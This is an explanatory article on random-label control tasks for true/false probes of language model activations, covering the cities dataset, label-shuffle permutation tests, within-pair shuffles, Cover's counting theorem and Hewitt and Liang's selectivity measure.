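# Random-label control tasks for true/false probes in language models

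## Truth probes and the need for a comparison score

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train to predict whether a statement is true or false from a language model's internal activations. A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Its activations are the long lists of numbers it computes while making that prediction. The probe receives only these numbers, not the text of the statement or any reply the model would write.

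Language models fluently produce false statements, sometimes even when the correct information seems to be available inside them. This is why truth probes attract interest. In an early attempt to extract the correct information, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a small neural network on the activations of two language models in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. On topics absent from its training data, the network distinguished true sentences from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Marks and Tegmark (2023) then used simpler probes and cleaner data in *The Geometry of Truth*, and one of their datasets conveniently illustrates the whole procedure.

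### The cities dataset

The dataset, *cities*, has 1,496 statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]." Marks and Tegmark took the names from Geonames, a public geographical database. They kept cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants, but dropped city-states, cities that share a name with another listed city, and cities outside a list of widely recognized countries. Each of the 748 remaining cities has one true and one false statement, so half of the statements are true. For example, "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" counts as true and "The city of Baghdad is in China" counts as false.

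The choice of the false country needs some care. China has a great many large cities. If one drew false countries evenly from the list, most statements ending in "China" would be true, and a classifier could do quite well from the last word alone. Marks and Tegmark therefore drew each false country with a probability equal to its share of the true statements, so that "China" ends roughly as many false statements as true ones. (Later studies do not always use the identical set. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, list 1,594 statements under the same name.)

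### From statement to score

The experimenter first runs the language model on a statement. The model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer has one vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in the experiments of Poulis and colleagues, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The experimenter then picks one layer and one token. This is usually the last token, which in *cities* is the period, because each position in models of this kind draws only on the tokens up to that point, so only the final position can reflect the whole sentence.

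Marks and Tegmark had a further reason for probing the last token. They ran a model on a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, then replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Chicago" changed to "Toronto". Replacements at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation, were among those that most shifted the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that the relevant signal may appear earlier, at the country name, and may not survive intact until the period.

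Next comes the fitting. Each statement in the training portion of the data now has a hidden state h and a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A common choice of classifier is logistic regression, which Poulis and colleagues set up as follows. They compute the average μ of the training hidden states, subtract it from each one, and look for a list of weights w such that

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

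comes as close as possible to the labels. The product w · (h − μ) is a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Writers on the subject often call w a "truth direction", since the probe does no more than measure how far a hidden state lies along it.

A good fit to the training statements means very little. Poulis and colleagues train a probe with 4,096 weights on 1,116 statements. With more weights than statements, a linear classifier can almost always reproduce any assignment of true and false labels to its training data. Probes should therefore be judged by their held-out score, the score on statements not used in training. Marks and Tegmark hold out a random 20% of *cities*, and Poulis and colleagues hold out 30% of their statements.

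Probe performance is usually reported as accuracy or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of held-out statements that the probe classifies correctly. It requires a cut-off, normally p = 0.5, and guessing on a balanced dataset gives about one half. AUROC requires no cut-off. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Suppose six statements, ordered from lowest probe score to highest, are false, false, true, false, true, true. Eight of the nine possible pairs of one true and one false statement are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy is four in six with the cut-off in the middle of the ranking, and five in six with the cut-off one place lower.

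The held-out score also depends on how one splits the data. A statement split randomly assigns individual statements to the training or test set. An entity split assigns whole entities, here cities, so all statements about Baghdad go into the same set. Under a statement split with 80% for training, about four in five held-out statements from *cities* have the other statement about the same city in the training set. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use an intermediate split for their own city dataset. They keep all statements that pair the same city and country in one part, so a statement and its negation stay together.

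The difference can be large. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of how to detect false answers, uses ScientistQA, a dataset with several questions about the same person. A small neural network trained on a Llama model's hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.904 when the data was split by question, and 0.765 when each person's questions were kept together. The paper notes that the two figures also differ in a second detail of the protocol, so shared persons may not explain the whole drop. A different detection method on the same model hardly changed (0.917 against 0.908). How much a shared entity raises the score evidently depends on how the classifier can use it.

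### What a high score may mean

Suppose a probe on *cities* reaches 95% accuracy on the 299 or so statements held out by Marks and Tegmark's rule. With that many statements, a probe that guessed at random would score between about 44% and 56% in 95 runs out of 100, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. But a probe score has no fixed meaning, as Garg (2026) writes in *How High Is 0.6?*, and at least three different situations could produce the 95%.

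Most researchers hope that a truth probe succeeds because the model represents something about truth and the probe reads it off. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked-out account of how such a representation could arise. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. In such data, registering whether the text so far is true helps the model predict what follows. The model first memorized individual facts, and only with longer training came to separate true statements from false ones along a line.

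But "something the model represents" need not be truth. In *cities*, true statements also tend to be more plausible. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. For the negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the correlation was −0.63. Results from Poulis and colleagues show how this may affect probes. Their probes on *cities* were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but from layer 4 to layer 10 the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on the negated statements. They ranked the false statement above the true one in nearly every pair, whereas probes that found no signal would have scored 0.5. One would expect this if the probes measured whether a city and a country belong together and ignored the word "not". The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

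The probe may instead have learned to separate true statements from false ones itself, without the model representing that distinction. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this possibility for probes of grammar: does the model's representation encode linguistic structure, "or has the probe just learned the task"? They argue that as long as the representation preserves the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. For *cities*, the hidden state at the period might encode little more than the identities of the city and the country, and the probe might learn from the labels which ones go together. A linear probe is less able to do this than a neural network because it can only add up contributions, and whether a city matches a country is not a sum of one fact about the city and another about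 the country. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had three hidden layers, so it was more able to learn the pairings itself, although testing it on unfamiliar topics gave some protection against this.

Finally, the procedure may be at fault. For example, the same entities may appear in the training and test data, or the best of 32 layers may be chosen by test-set score and that same score reported. The labels can also be at fault. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict from hidden states whether a model's written conclusions are correct. With labels from crude keyword matching, probes scored 0.856, but ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and format, scored 0.870. Keyword overlap depends partly on an answer's surface features, so anything correlated with those features could predict it. With labels from two independent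 judges, the simple features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points on one of the models.

### The random-label control

These cases can't be distinguished from a 95% accuracy alone. One remedy is to compare it with the score from a random-label control, which is any rerun of the probe's training with random labels in place of the real ones. The simplest version shuffles the labels among the statements. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a typical recipe, which shuffles the training labels, leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged, and then retrains and scores the probe. If the retrained probe still beats chance, the balance of labels or the fitting procedure partly explains the original accuracy. Usually it doesn't beat chance. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), for instance, accuracy on a three-way task fell to the chance level of 0.33.

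Hewitt and Liang's control task assigns each kind of item a random label and keeps that label wherever the item occurs, in both training and test data. In their experiments the items were words. In the *cities* dataset, one could toss a coin once for each city and label both statements about Baghdad "true" if its coin came up heads. These labels are unrelated to geography, so a probe can predict them on held-out statements only by identifying the city and reproducing the label it had in training.

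Selectivity is the held-out score on the real labels minus the held-out score on the control labels. A probe that scored 95% on the real labels of *cities* and 60% on the coin-toss labels would have a selectivity of 35 points. Hewitt and Liang defined it using accuracy, while some recent work, such as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), uses AUROC.

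Researchers have used the term "control task" more loosely since 2019. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and doesn't mention a rule that ties the labels to words or entities. Two papers may therefore both report "selectivity" but have subtracted scores from quite different control tasks.

### Three views of what the control is for

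The loose usage reflects different ideas of what the comparison should achieve. One is that the control is a significance test. The researcher shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled labels score as well as the real ones. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) applies this reasoning to matched pairs by randomly swapping the two labels within a pair, and does not run the test with fewer than eight distinct pairs. It also warns that a significant result does not prove "semantic correctness". Such a test can establish only that the labels have some connection with the hidden states.

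Hewitt and Liang wanted the control to measure how much a given probe can memorize from a given representation, so the random labels have to be learnable. A control score well above chance therefore doesn't indicate a mistake. A small gap between the real and control scores counts against the probe, even if no shuffle came near the real score. In their experiments on grammar, they found probes with almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity.

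Another view is that other measures would serve better than random labels of either sort. Garg's proposal fits this view, although it is not aimed at random labels in particular. He compares the probe's score with a floor, the score that a declared set of simple inputs already allows, and with a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows. For a truth probe, the natural floor is the wording-only score, which comes from a classifier given the text of the statements and nothing from the language model.

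These views can lead to different conclusions about the same result. Suppose that shuffling the labels of a truth dataset among its statements lowers the probe's AUROC to 0.50. For a significance test, this is the desired result. But it shows almost nothing about memorization, because labels assigned without a rule give the probe nothing to carry over to the held-out statements. It also doesn't rule out a giveaway in the wording, because the shuffle breaks the link between labels and wording along with every other link. For example, the truth dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs a true and a false statement about each subject, in the same sentence pattern, yet for statements about given names a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 from cues in the spelling.

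## Shuffling labels among statements: the control as a significance test

The most common random-label control shuffles the labels among the statements. It provides little evidence about memorization, but statisticians devised the method to answer a narrower question, which is whether a score this high could easily arise if the labels were unrelated to the hidden states. It is hard to improve on for that purpose. It requires no formula for how the score would be distributed by chance, so it works with any classifier, with accuracy or AUROC, and with procedures too complicated to analyse mathematically.

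### The procedure

The method reached classifiers well before anyone probed a language model. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, wanted to know whether a classifier that distinguished the brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people had found a real difference. They had 100 people and a great many measurements per scan, a predicament that anyone who trains a probe on a few hundred statements will recognize. Adapted to truth probes, the procedure is:

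1. Run the whole analysis with the real labels (split the data, fit the probe, choose any settings) and record the held-out score S.
2. Shuffle the labels among the statements and leave the hidden states alone.
3. Run the same analysis again from the start with the shuffled labels, and record its held-out score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores that are at least S) / (B + 1).

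The language model runs only once per statement, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the hidden states. The extra computation comes from refitting the probe after each shuffle. With 200 shuffles, 32 layers and five-fold cross-validation (in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set), the researcher fits 32,000 small classifiers.

With B = 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/201, or about 0.005. This value appears often in work on probes, and usually means only that none of the 200 shuffles matched the real score, which leaves open whether any of 10,000 shuffles would have.

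The 1 in the formula may look like a fussy correction, but the test is wrong without it. If the labels are unrelated to the hidden states, the real score is just one of B + 1 scores produced in the same way, so it is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. The chance that it comes first is 1/(B + 1), not zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what happens if one divides the count by B instead. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, one would declare a result significant whenever at most one shuffle matched it, and that happens by luck in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5%. With 200 shuffles the error rate is 5.5%, which hardly matters for a single test. It matters a great deal for many tests. Phipson and Smyth imagine a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, in which about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even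 if none of them had any effect, and no later correction could remove a zero. (The formula with the 1 errs slightly on the safe side when the same shuffle can come up twice, but for datasets of ordinary size the difference is negligible.)

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found "a real class structure in the data". The Python library scikit-learn includes their version as the function *permutation_test_score*. In the accompanying example, a logistic regression scores 0.810 on the real labels and an average of 0.505 on 100 shuffles, with a standard deviation of 0.057. No shuffle reaches 0.810, so p is 1/101.

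### The null hypothesis

Golland and Fischl write the null hypothesis for the plain shuffle as p(x | y = 1) = p(x | y = −1). For a truth probe, this means that the hidden states of true and false statements have exactly the same distribution. A small p-value is evidence against this hypothesis, but any difference between the distributions makes it false, whether the difference concerns truth, plausibility, sentence length or the country at the end of the sentence.

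Under the null hypothesis, every relabelling that the shuffle can produce must also be as likely as the real labelling, a property called exchangeability. Without it, the real score would not be one of B + 1 scores of the same kind, and the argument about its rank would fail. Independent statements with independent labels have this property. The paired statements of the *cities* dataset do not, because a plain shuffle gives both statements about a city the same label for about 374 of the 748 cities, which never occurs in the real data.

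This can make the p-value too small. Suppose a useless probe calls exactly one statement of each pair true, perhaps because it scores some countries higher than others. It then gets both statements of a pair right or both wrong, so on 150 held-out pairs its accuracy varies like the share of heads in 150 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. Shuffling the labels freely across the 300 statements gives a standard deviation of only 2.9 points, which understates how much the probe's accuracy can vary by chance. Shuffling labels only within each pair avoids this.

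Even a valid p-value does not measure how well a probe works. Golland and Fischl trained their classifier on 40 people and tested it on 10, 20 or 40 others. The error rate barely changed (0.30, 0.29 and 0.29), but the p-value fell from 0.17 to 0.05 and then to 0.007. Truth datasets can be much larger. On 3,000 independent held-out statements, an accuracy of 52% would be significant at the usual threshold but too low for the probe to be useful.

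### Why training accuracy is uninformative

The procedure compares held-out scores because, in the usual setting, training scores cannot distinguish real labels from shuffled ones. A counting theorem explains why. Suppose P points lie in a space of N dimensions, and each point receives one of two labels by a coin toss. The theorem gives the probability that some flat boundary through the origin separates the points with one label from the points with the other.

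There are 2^P ways to label the points. If the points are in general position, which means that every set of N or fewer of them is linearly independent, the number of labellings that such a boundary can produce is

C(P, N) = 2 × [ (P−1 choose 0) + (P−1 choose 1) + … + (P−1 choose N−1) ],

and the probability is C(P, N) / 2^P. The result usually goes under the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in 1965, although *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (2024) traces the count to the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) proves it by adding one point at a time. A labelling of the first P − 1 points that some boundary produces always extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when one of its boundaries passes through the new point, and there are C(P−1, N−1) such labellings,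 because forcing the boundary through a given point uses up a dimension. So C(P, N) = C(P−1, N) + C(P−1, N−1), and the formula follows.

A free offset lets a probe place its boundary anywhere, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. For the four corners of a square in the plane, P = 4 and N is therefore 3 rather than 2. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. In the other two, the corners on one diagonal are "true" and those on the other are "false".

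A truth dataset of 3,000 statements with 80% used for training gives P = 2,400, and a model whose hidden states have 5,120 numbers gives N = 5,120. The sum in the formula runs up to (2,399 choose 5,119), but every term beyond (2,399 choose 2,399) is zero. The remaining terms form the complete row of binomial coefficients, which adds up to 2^2,399. Doubling this gives 2^2,400, the number of possible labellings, so the probability of separation is exactly 1. For any shuffle of the training labels, some linear probe reproduces the shuffled labels without error.

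More data would help only if there were far more of it. Separation is certain up to 5,120 statements, and its probability is exactly one half at 10,240, twice the number of dimensions. The probability falls sharply around that point, from about 99% with 10,000 statements to below 1% with 10,500, according to the approximation in the lecture notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. Few truth datasets are close to that size. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had 100 prompts and 8,192 numbers for each, and points out that a probe with far more dimensions than examples fits its training data perfectly whether or not there is any signal.

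Real hidden states are not random points, so they may not be in general position. The clearest failure occurs before the first layer, when every statement ends with a period and the probe reads the hidden state at that period. The vector then represents only the period, so it is the same for a true statement and its false partner, and no boundary can separate even the real labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) uses this as a check, since the AUROC must start at exactly 0.500. When the period was left out, so that the last word of the statement was the answer, the average over six models at the same stage was 0.534. In later layers the vectors also carry information about the words that differ between statements, so two vectors are unlikely to be identical. A penalty on large weights can also prevent a probe from reaching the perfect fit that the theorem allows. Its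 training accuracy then depends largely on the strength of the penalty and is no more informative about truth than a perfect fit would be.

### Why every probe scores one half

On held-out statements, by contrast, no probe, however powerful, can be expected to beat chance on shuffled labels. Suppose we label each statement by a separate fair coin flip, train the probe on some of the statements, and have it predict the label of a held-out one. The prediction may depend in any way on the hidden states and the training labels, but it is independent of the held-out statement's coin flip. Whether the probe predicts "true" or "false", it is therefore correct with probability one half. Its expected accuracy is exactly 0.5, and so is its expected AUROC.

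Nothing in this argument mentions the probe. It applies to a logistic regression, to the network with three hidden layers that Azaria and Mitchell used, and to a lookup table that stores the training statements verbatim. With one training set and one test set of K statements, even the spread is the same for all of them, because the number of correct answers follows the distribution of heads in K coin tosses. (A shuffle that keeps the total number of true labels fixed makes the coins slightly dependent, which can push the average a little below one half.)

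This control therefore cannot rank probes by their capacity to memorize. If the control score is always about 0.5, then selectivity is just the real score minus 0.5. A probe with 97% accuracy has a selectivity of 47 points and one with 95% has 45, so the ranking is the same as by accuracy. This kind of control could not have produced Hewitt and Liang's finding that probes of nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in selectivity. That finding required each word to keep its random label in the test data, so that a probe that had memorized the labels would score higher.

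The two controls are easy to confuse because descriptions of them often leave out that recurrence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions only random labels on inputs, yet it treats control accuracy as a baseline for how well a probe can extract random patterns, and high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. A reader who followed that description literally and labeled each statement by coin toss would get a baseline of one half for any probe, and could report high selectivity for every probe with high accuracy. The survey's advice to report control tasks is sound only if the control labels follow a rule that the probe could in principle learn.

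Some researchers shuffle only the training labels and score the refitted probe against the real test labels. With balanced classes the average accuracy is still 0.5, because each shuffled labelling is as likely as its mirror image, in which every label is reversed. A probe fitted to the mirror image gives the opposite answers, so the two accuracies add up to 1. The spread can be much larger than for a full shuffle. If truth is the most prominent difference among the hidden states, a probe fitted to shuffled labels may happen to separate true statements from false ones and score 0.9, or separate them with the answers reversed and score 0.1. High scores on individual shuffles therefore don't indicate a mistake, but they make it harder for the real score to stand out.

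### Shuffling within pairs, topics and templates

A plain shuffle breaks every link between labels and statements, so we can't tell from a small p-value which link produced the real score. Restricting the shuffle narrows this down, because any link it preserves is also available to the probes refitted on the shuffled labels, and so cannot explain why the real score is higher.

Suppose a dataset has 500 statements about cities, 80% of them true, and 500 about animals, 20% of them true. A probe that recognizes only the topic can answer "true" for cities and "false" for animals and be right 80% of the time. Shuffling the labels across the whole dataset makes this score look significant, because probes refitted to the shuffled labels score around 50%. If the labels are shuffled only within each topic, cities remain 80% true, so the refitted probes also reach about 80% by recognizing the topic,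 and the real score no longer stands out. Shuffling within each template likewise controls for sentence patterns, such as statements with "not" being true more often than the rest. In scikit-learn, a single option restricts the shuffle to such groups.

The tightest version of this test uses minimal pairs, which are two statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In Vicidomini's test, each shuffle tosses a coin for every pair and swaps its two labels on heads, so each pair still has one statement labelled true and one labelled false. Neither topic nor entity can help the real probe predict the labels, because half of the statements about each topic and each entity are true. This shuffle also solves the problem of exchangeability in *cities*. If a model's hidden states did not depend on which of the two statements is true, every combination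 of swaps would be as likely as the real labelling.

The swap cannot rule out a cue in the words that differ, such as the surplus of true statements ending in "China" that Marks and Tegmark took care to avoid. A probe that recognized "China" would gain accuracy from such a surplus with the real labels but not with the swapped ones. The significant result would be correct, but it would come from the probe detecting the word "China", not truth.

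The swap requires both statements of a pair to be in the same fold, either both in the training data or both in the test data. Swapping labels within a pair always leaves them opposite, so if one statement about Baghdad were in the training data and the other in the test data, the training label would determine the test label. The coin-toss argument for a score of one half would then no longer hold. A probe that detected the topic Baghdad and repeated the label from training would be wrong every time. Vicidomini keeps pairs together because splitting them would leak the shared topic.

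The test also needs enough pairs. With n pairs there are 2^n combinations of swaps, but reversing every label in both the training and the test data normally leaves the held-out score unchanged, so the real labelling ties with its full reversal. The smallest possible p is therefore 2/2^n, which is 0.06 for five pairs and 0.03 for six. The minimum of eight pairs in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* allows values just below 0.01.

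Kong and Li (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Target*, use groups differently. They train a linear classifier on hidden states to tell whether a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns a different claim. Their training data has 144 prompts from 18 scenarios, and prompts from the same scenario closely resemble each other. For each of 1,000 permutations, they draw one remapping of the labels per scenario and apply it to all of that scenario's prompts, so "favours" might become "unresolved" throughout one scenario. They then refit the classifier and score it on 49 separate pairs of prompts, whose labels they leave unchanged. This randomizes labels by scenario rather than by prompt, which is more cautious when prompts within a scenario are so similar. The classifiers for all three language models they tested beat this null.

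With only two labels, a one-to-one remapping either leaves a group's labels unchanged or reverses all of them. This is the same as the within-pair swap for a minimal pair, but it differs from a within-group shuffle for larger groups. If eight of a template's ten statements are true, shuffling within the template always leaves eight statements labeled true but changes which ones. Remapping gives the original eight the same label as each other but sometimes labels them all false, so the template's base rate is no longer fixed.

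| Shuffle | What stays as in the real data | What a small p-value may still reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Among all statements | Total number of true statements | Truth, topic, template, entity or wording |
| Within each topic or template | Share of true statements in each group | Any difference between true and false statements in the same group |
| Within each minimal pair | One true and one false statement per pair | Truth, or a giveaway in the words that differ |
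| One reversal per group | Which statements in a group share a label | Anything that goes with truth in the same direction across groups |

### What each shuffle has to repeat

Shuffling is valuable because researchers typically scan the layers, tune the penalty, reuse the data in cross-validation and report the best result. A shuffle can account for all of this if the shuffled labels go through the same steps. Shuffling isn't really necessary in the rare case of a single probe, at a layer fixed in advance, tested on one held-out set of independent statements. There, the number of correct answers under the null hypothesis follows a binomial distribution, which can be looked up in a table.

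Suppose the labels are meaningless and a researcher tests 32 layers, each at the 5% level. If the layers were independent, there would be an 81% chance that at least one passed. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the true figure is lower, but no simple formula gives it. Vicidomini avoids the problem by using the highest held-out AUROC over all layers as the test statistic. He computes it for the real labels, then repeats the whole scan for each of 200 within-pair shuffles. On his set of 45 pairs, the best layer averaged 0.588 across the shuffles, and the excess over 0.5 came from the scan alone. The real labels scored far higher, with p = 1/201.

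Comparing each layer only with its own shuffles is weaker, even if every shuffle includes a refit. Jalal-Kamali probed every fourth layer of an 80-layer Llama model to predict whether it would answer a prompt or ask for clarification, and reran the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any shuffle. But the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1/201, and a standard correction for testing 20 layers multiplies it by 20, to about 0.10. No result could therefore have been significant after correction, however strong the signal. This correction requires at least 399 shuffles, but 200 are enough if the test statistic is the highest score over all layers. What the probe detected probably matters more here than the p-value. A probe on a much smaller model, which had never produced the responses in question,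 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72, against 0.87 for the large model, so much of what the probe picked up must have been in the prompts themselves.

The penalty on large weights should be handled the same way as the layer. If a researcher tries five penalties with the real labels, keeps the one with the best held-out score, and then uses only that one for the shuffles, the real-label score is the best of five attempts, while each shuffled score comes from only one. Kong and Li avoided this in their main results by fixing the penalty before looking at the test data. In a further test, they selected the penalty from five values by cross-validation and repeated the selection within every permutation. Jalal-Kamali chose the penalty by nested cross-validation and included this step in each rerun.

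Brain-imaging researchers applied the same rule to their own choices. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* varied the share of measurements its classifier used, from the top 10% to all of them, in ten steps. It repeated all ten steps for each of 10,000 label shuffles and kept the highest accuracy from each shuffle.

A tempting shortcut is to skip refitting the probes after each shuffle. The researcher trains them once with the real labels, keeps each item's score, and shuffles the labels against these fixed scores, which takes seconds. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, which studied whether the activations of code-writing models can be used to predict that a program will pass its tests. Their probe direction is the average activation of passing programs minus that of failing ones,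 computed in five folds. They shuffled the labels 200 times among attempts at the same programming problem and repeated the choice of layer each time, but did not recompute the directions.

In cross-validation, each label is used twice. It helps fit the probes that score the other folds, and it is the correct answer when its own fold is scored. Shuffling the labels while keeping the scores fixed randomizes only the second use. Suppose there are two folds, and the difference between the two class averages is a in the first fold and b in the second. The direction a separates the classes in the second fold by a · b, and the direction b separates the classes in the first fold by the same amount, so a chance separation in one fold appears equally in the other. With fixed scores, the two folds vary independently and their chance deviations partly cancel, which makes the variance of the combined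 separation half what it should be. The same factor of two applies with five equal folds. As a result, the separations computed from shuffled labels lie too close to chance, and the p-values are too small.

Miglani and colleagues write that a proper calibration would require refitting under each permutation. For this reason, among others, they compare only the point estimates and claim no significance. Shuffling the test labels against fixed scores is still a valid test of a particular finished probe if the test set played no part in training it or choosing its layer, and if the shuffle respects any pairs or groups.

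For some methods, refitting on shuffled labels changes little. Vicidomini finds his truth direction without training a classifier. He takes the difference d between the two hidden states of each pair and computes the direction along which these differences are largest. Swapping a pair's labels turns d into −d, but the calculation depends on products of d with itself, in which the sign cancels. Every shuffle therefore gives the same line at a given layer. The labels affect only which end of the line counts as "true" and how the held-out pairs are scored. A small p-value in this case shows that true statements lie consistently towards one end of the line, but not that the labels were needed to find it.

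Refitting also cannot reveal errors made before the labels were shuffled. Suppose a researcher uses the labels of the whole dataset to pick the 50 most promising of 4,096 activations, and only then splits the data. If the researcher picks the activations once, with the real labels, the shuffled scores stay near one half and the inflated real score looks highly significant. Repeating the selection after each shuffle reveals the mistake, because the shuffled scores then rise well above one half.

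## One random label per entity or template: the control as a test of memorization

Unlike a label shuffle, Hewitt and Liang's control task can detect memorization, because the same words or cities appear in the held-out data with the same random labels.

The best argument for such a control is that it is easy to credit the model with what the probe has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, points out that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images just because a neural network can be trained on its pictures. The post describes a toy language with three parts of speech and a representation that sorts words into only two groups. If the representation also identifies each word, a probe can memorize the words' parts of speech and so distinguish all three. It would score well on held-out data, and a researcher might conclude that the model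 distinguishes three parts of speech when it distinguishes only two. A probe trained on shuffled labels would still score at chance, so that test would miss the problem. Giving each word a fixed random label would expose it, because the probe could memorize those labels too.

### The original experiments

Hewitt and Liang require the labels in a control task to be both structured and random. Structured means that a label depends only on the word type (the word itself rather than one occurrence of it), and random means that each type's label is drawn independently. Their main experiment used part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags. For the control, they drew a tag for each word type, with common tags more likely. "Pizza", for example, might be labeled a past-tense verb every time it appears. Most words in the held-out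 sentences also appear in the 39,832 training sentences, so a probe that has memorized the tags for those words will label them correctly.

The hidden states came from the first layer of ELMo, an older language model. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of a linear probe and of a neural network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
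| Linear, dropout 0.4 | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network, dropout 0.4 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

With default settings, the network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. The large gap on the random tags suggests that the network memorizes more, and that this explains its small lead on the real tags. Someone who saw only the real-tag results would prefer the network and might take its lead as a sign of grammatical information that a linear probe cannot reach.

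The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The network often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often tagged it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the network picked up "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them into a distinction of its own. This hypothesis matters for truth probes because a flexible probe might combine a city and a country in the same way.

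Some ways of restraining a probe worked much better than others. A linear probe for 45 tags has one weight vector per tag, and limiting its rank to 10 makes all 45 vectors mixtures of the same ten. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on the real tags and by 7.2 points on the control. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 had a similar but larger effect. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, randomly switches off parts of the probe's input and hidden layers during training. It slightly raised the network's control accuracy. Training on fewer sentences did help with tagging, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of arbitrary labels.

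Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, was most useful on a second task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. A weight decay of 0.1 lowered a network's control score from 93.0 to 84.3 and its real score from 92.3 to 90.5. Narrowing the gap between training and test scores, the usual reason for choosing such a penalty, is a poor guide here because a probe that has memorized each word's label scores well on both.

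A linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, so earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the control score fell from 71.2 on the first layer to 65.2 on the second, and selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. The first layer is closer to the input words, which may make it easier for a probe to identify each word and use that as a clue to its part of speech. Neural network probes scored 97.1 on an untrained version of the model and 97.0 on the trained second layer. Those scores alone would suggest that training had taught that layer nothing about grammar, but selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained version and 8.8 on the trained layer. According to the blog post, selectivity does not prove that the second layer is better and "merely reopens the question."

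The control score depends on the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially for all three of its probing methods when it replaced the trained model with a random one. The control therefore measures what a particular probe can memorize from a particular layer of a particular model, and researchers must rerun it whenever the probe, layer or model changes.

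### One coin per city

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) describe building a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, then relabeling the whole corpus accordingly. They consider such controls inapplicable to sentence-level tasks. For their own sentence-level task, sorting news articles by topic, they instead compared their probes with probes on an untrained network. Truth is also a sentence-level label, and a truth dataset seldom contains the same statement twice. But its statements share entities, so random labels can be assigned by entity, as they are by word type in tagging.

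Structured controls with two labels, such as one coin toss per city, have been used before. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (2021) randomly assigned each word type a yes or no for every grammatical feature, with the probability of a yes matched to the feature's frequency. If 4 words in 100 had a feature, each word type received it with probability 0.04. In a truth dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, the same rule assigns each label with probability 0.5.

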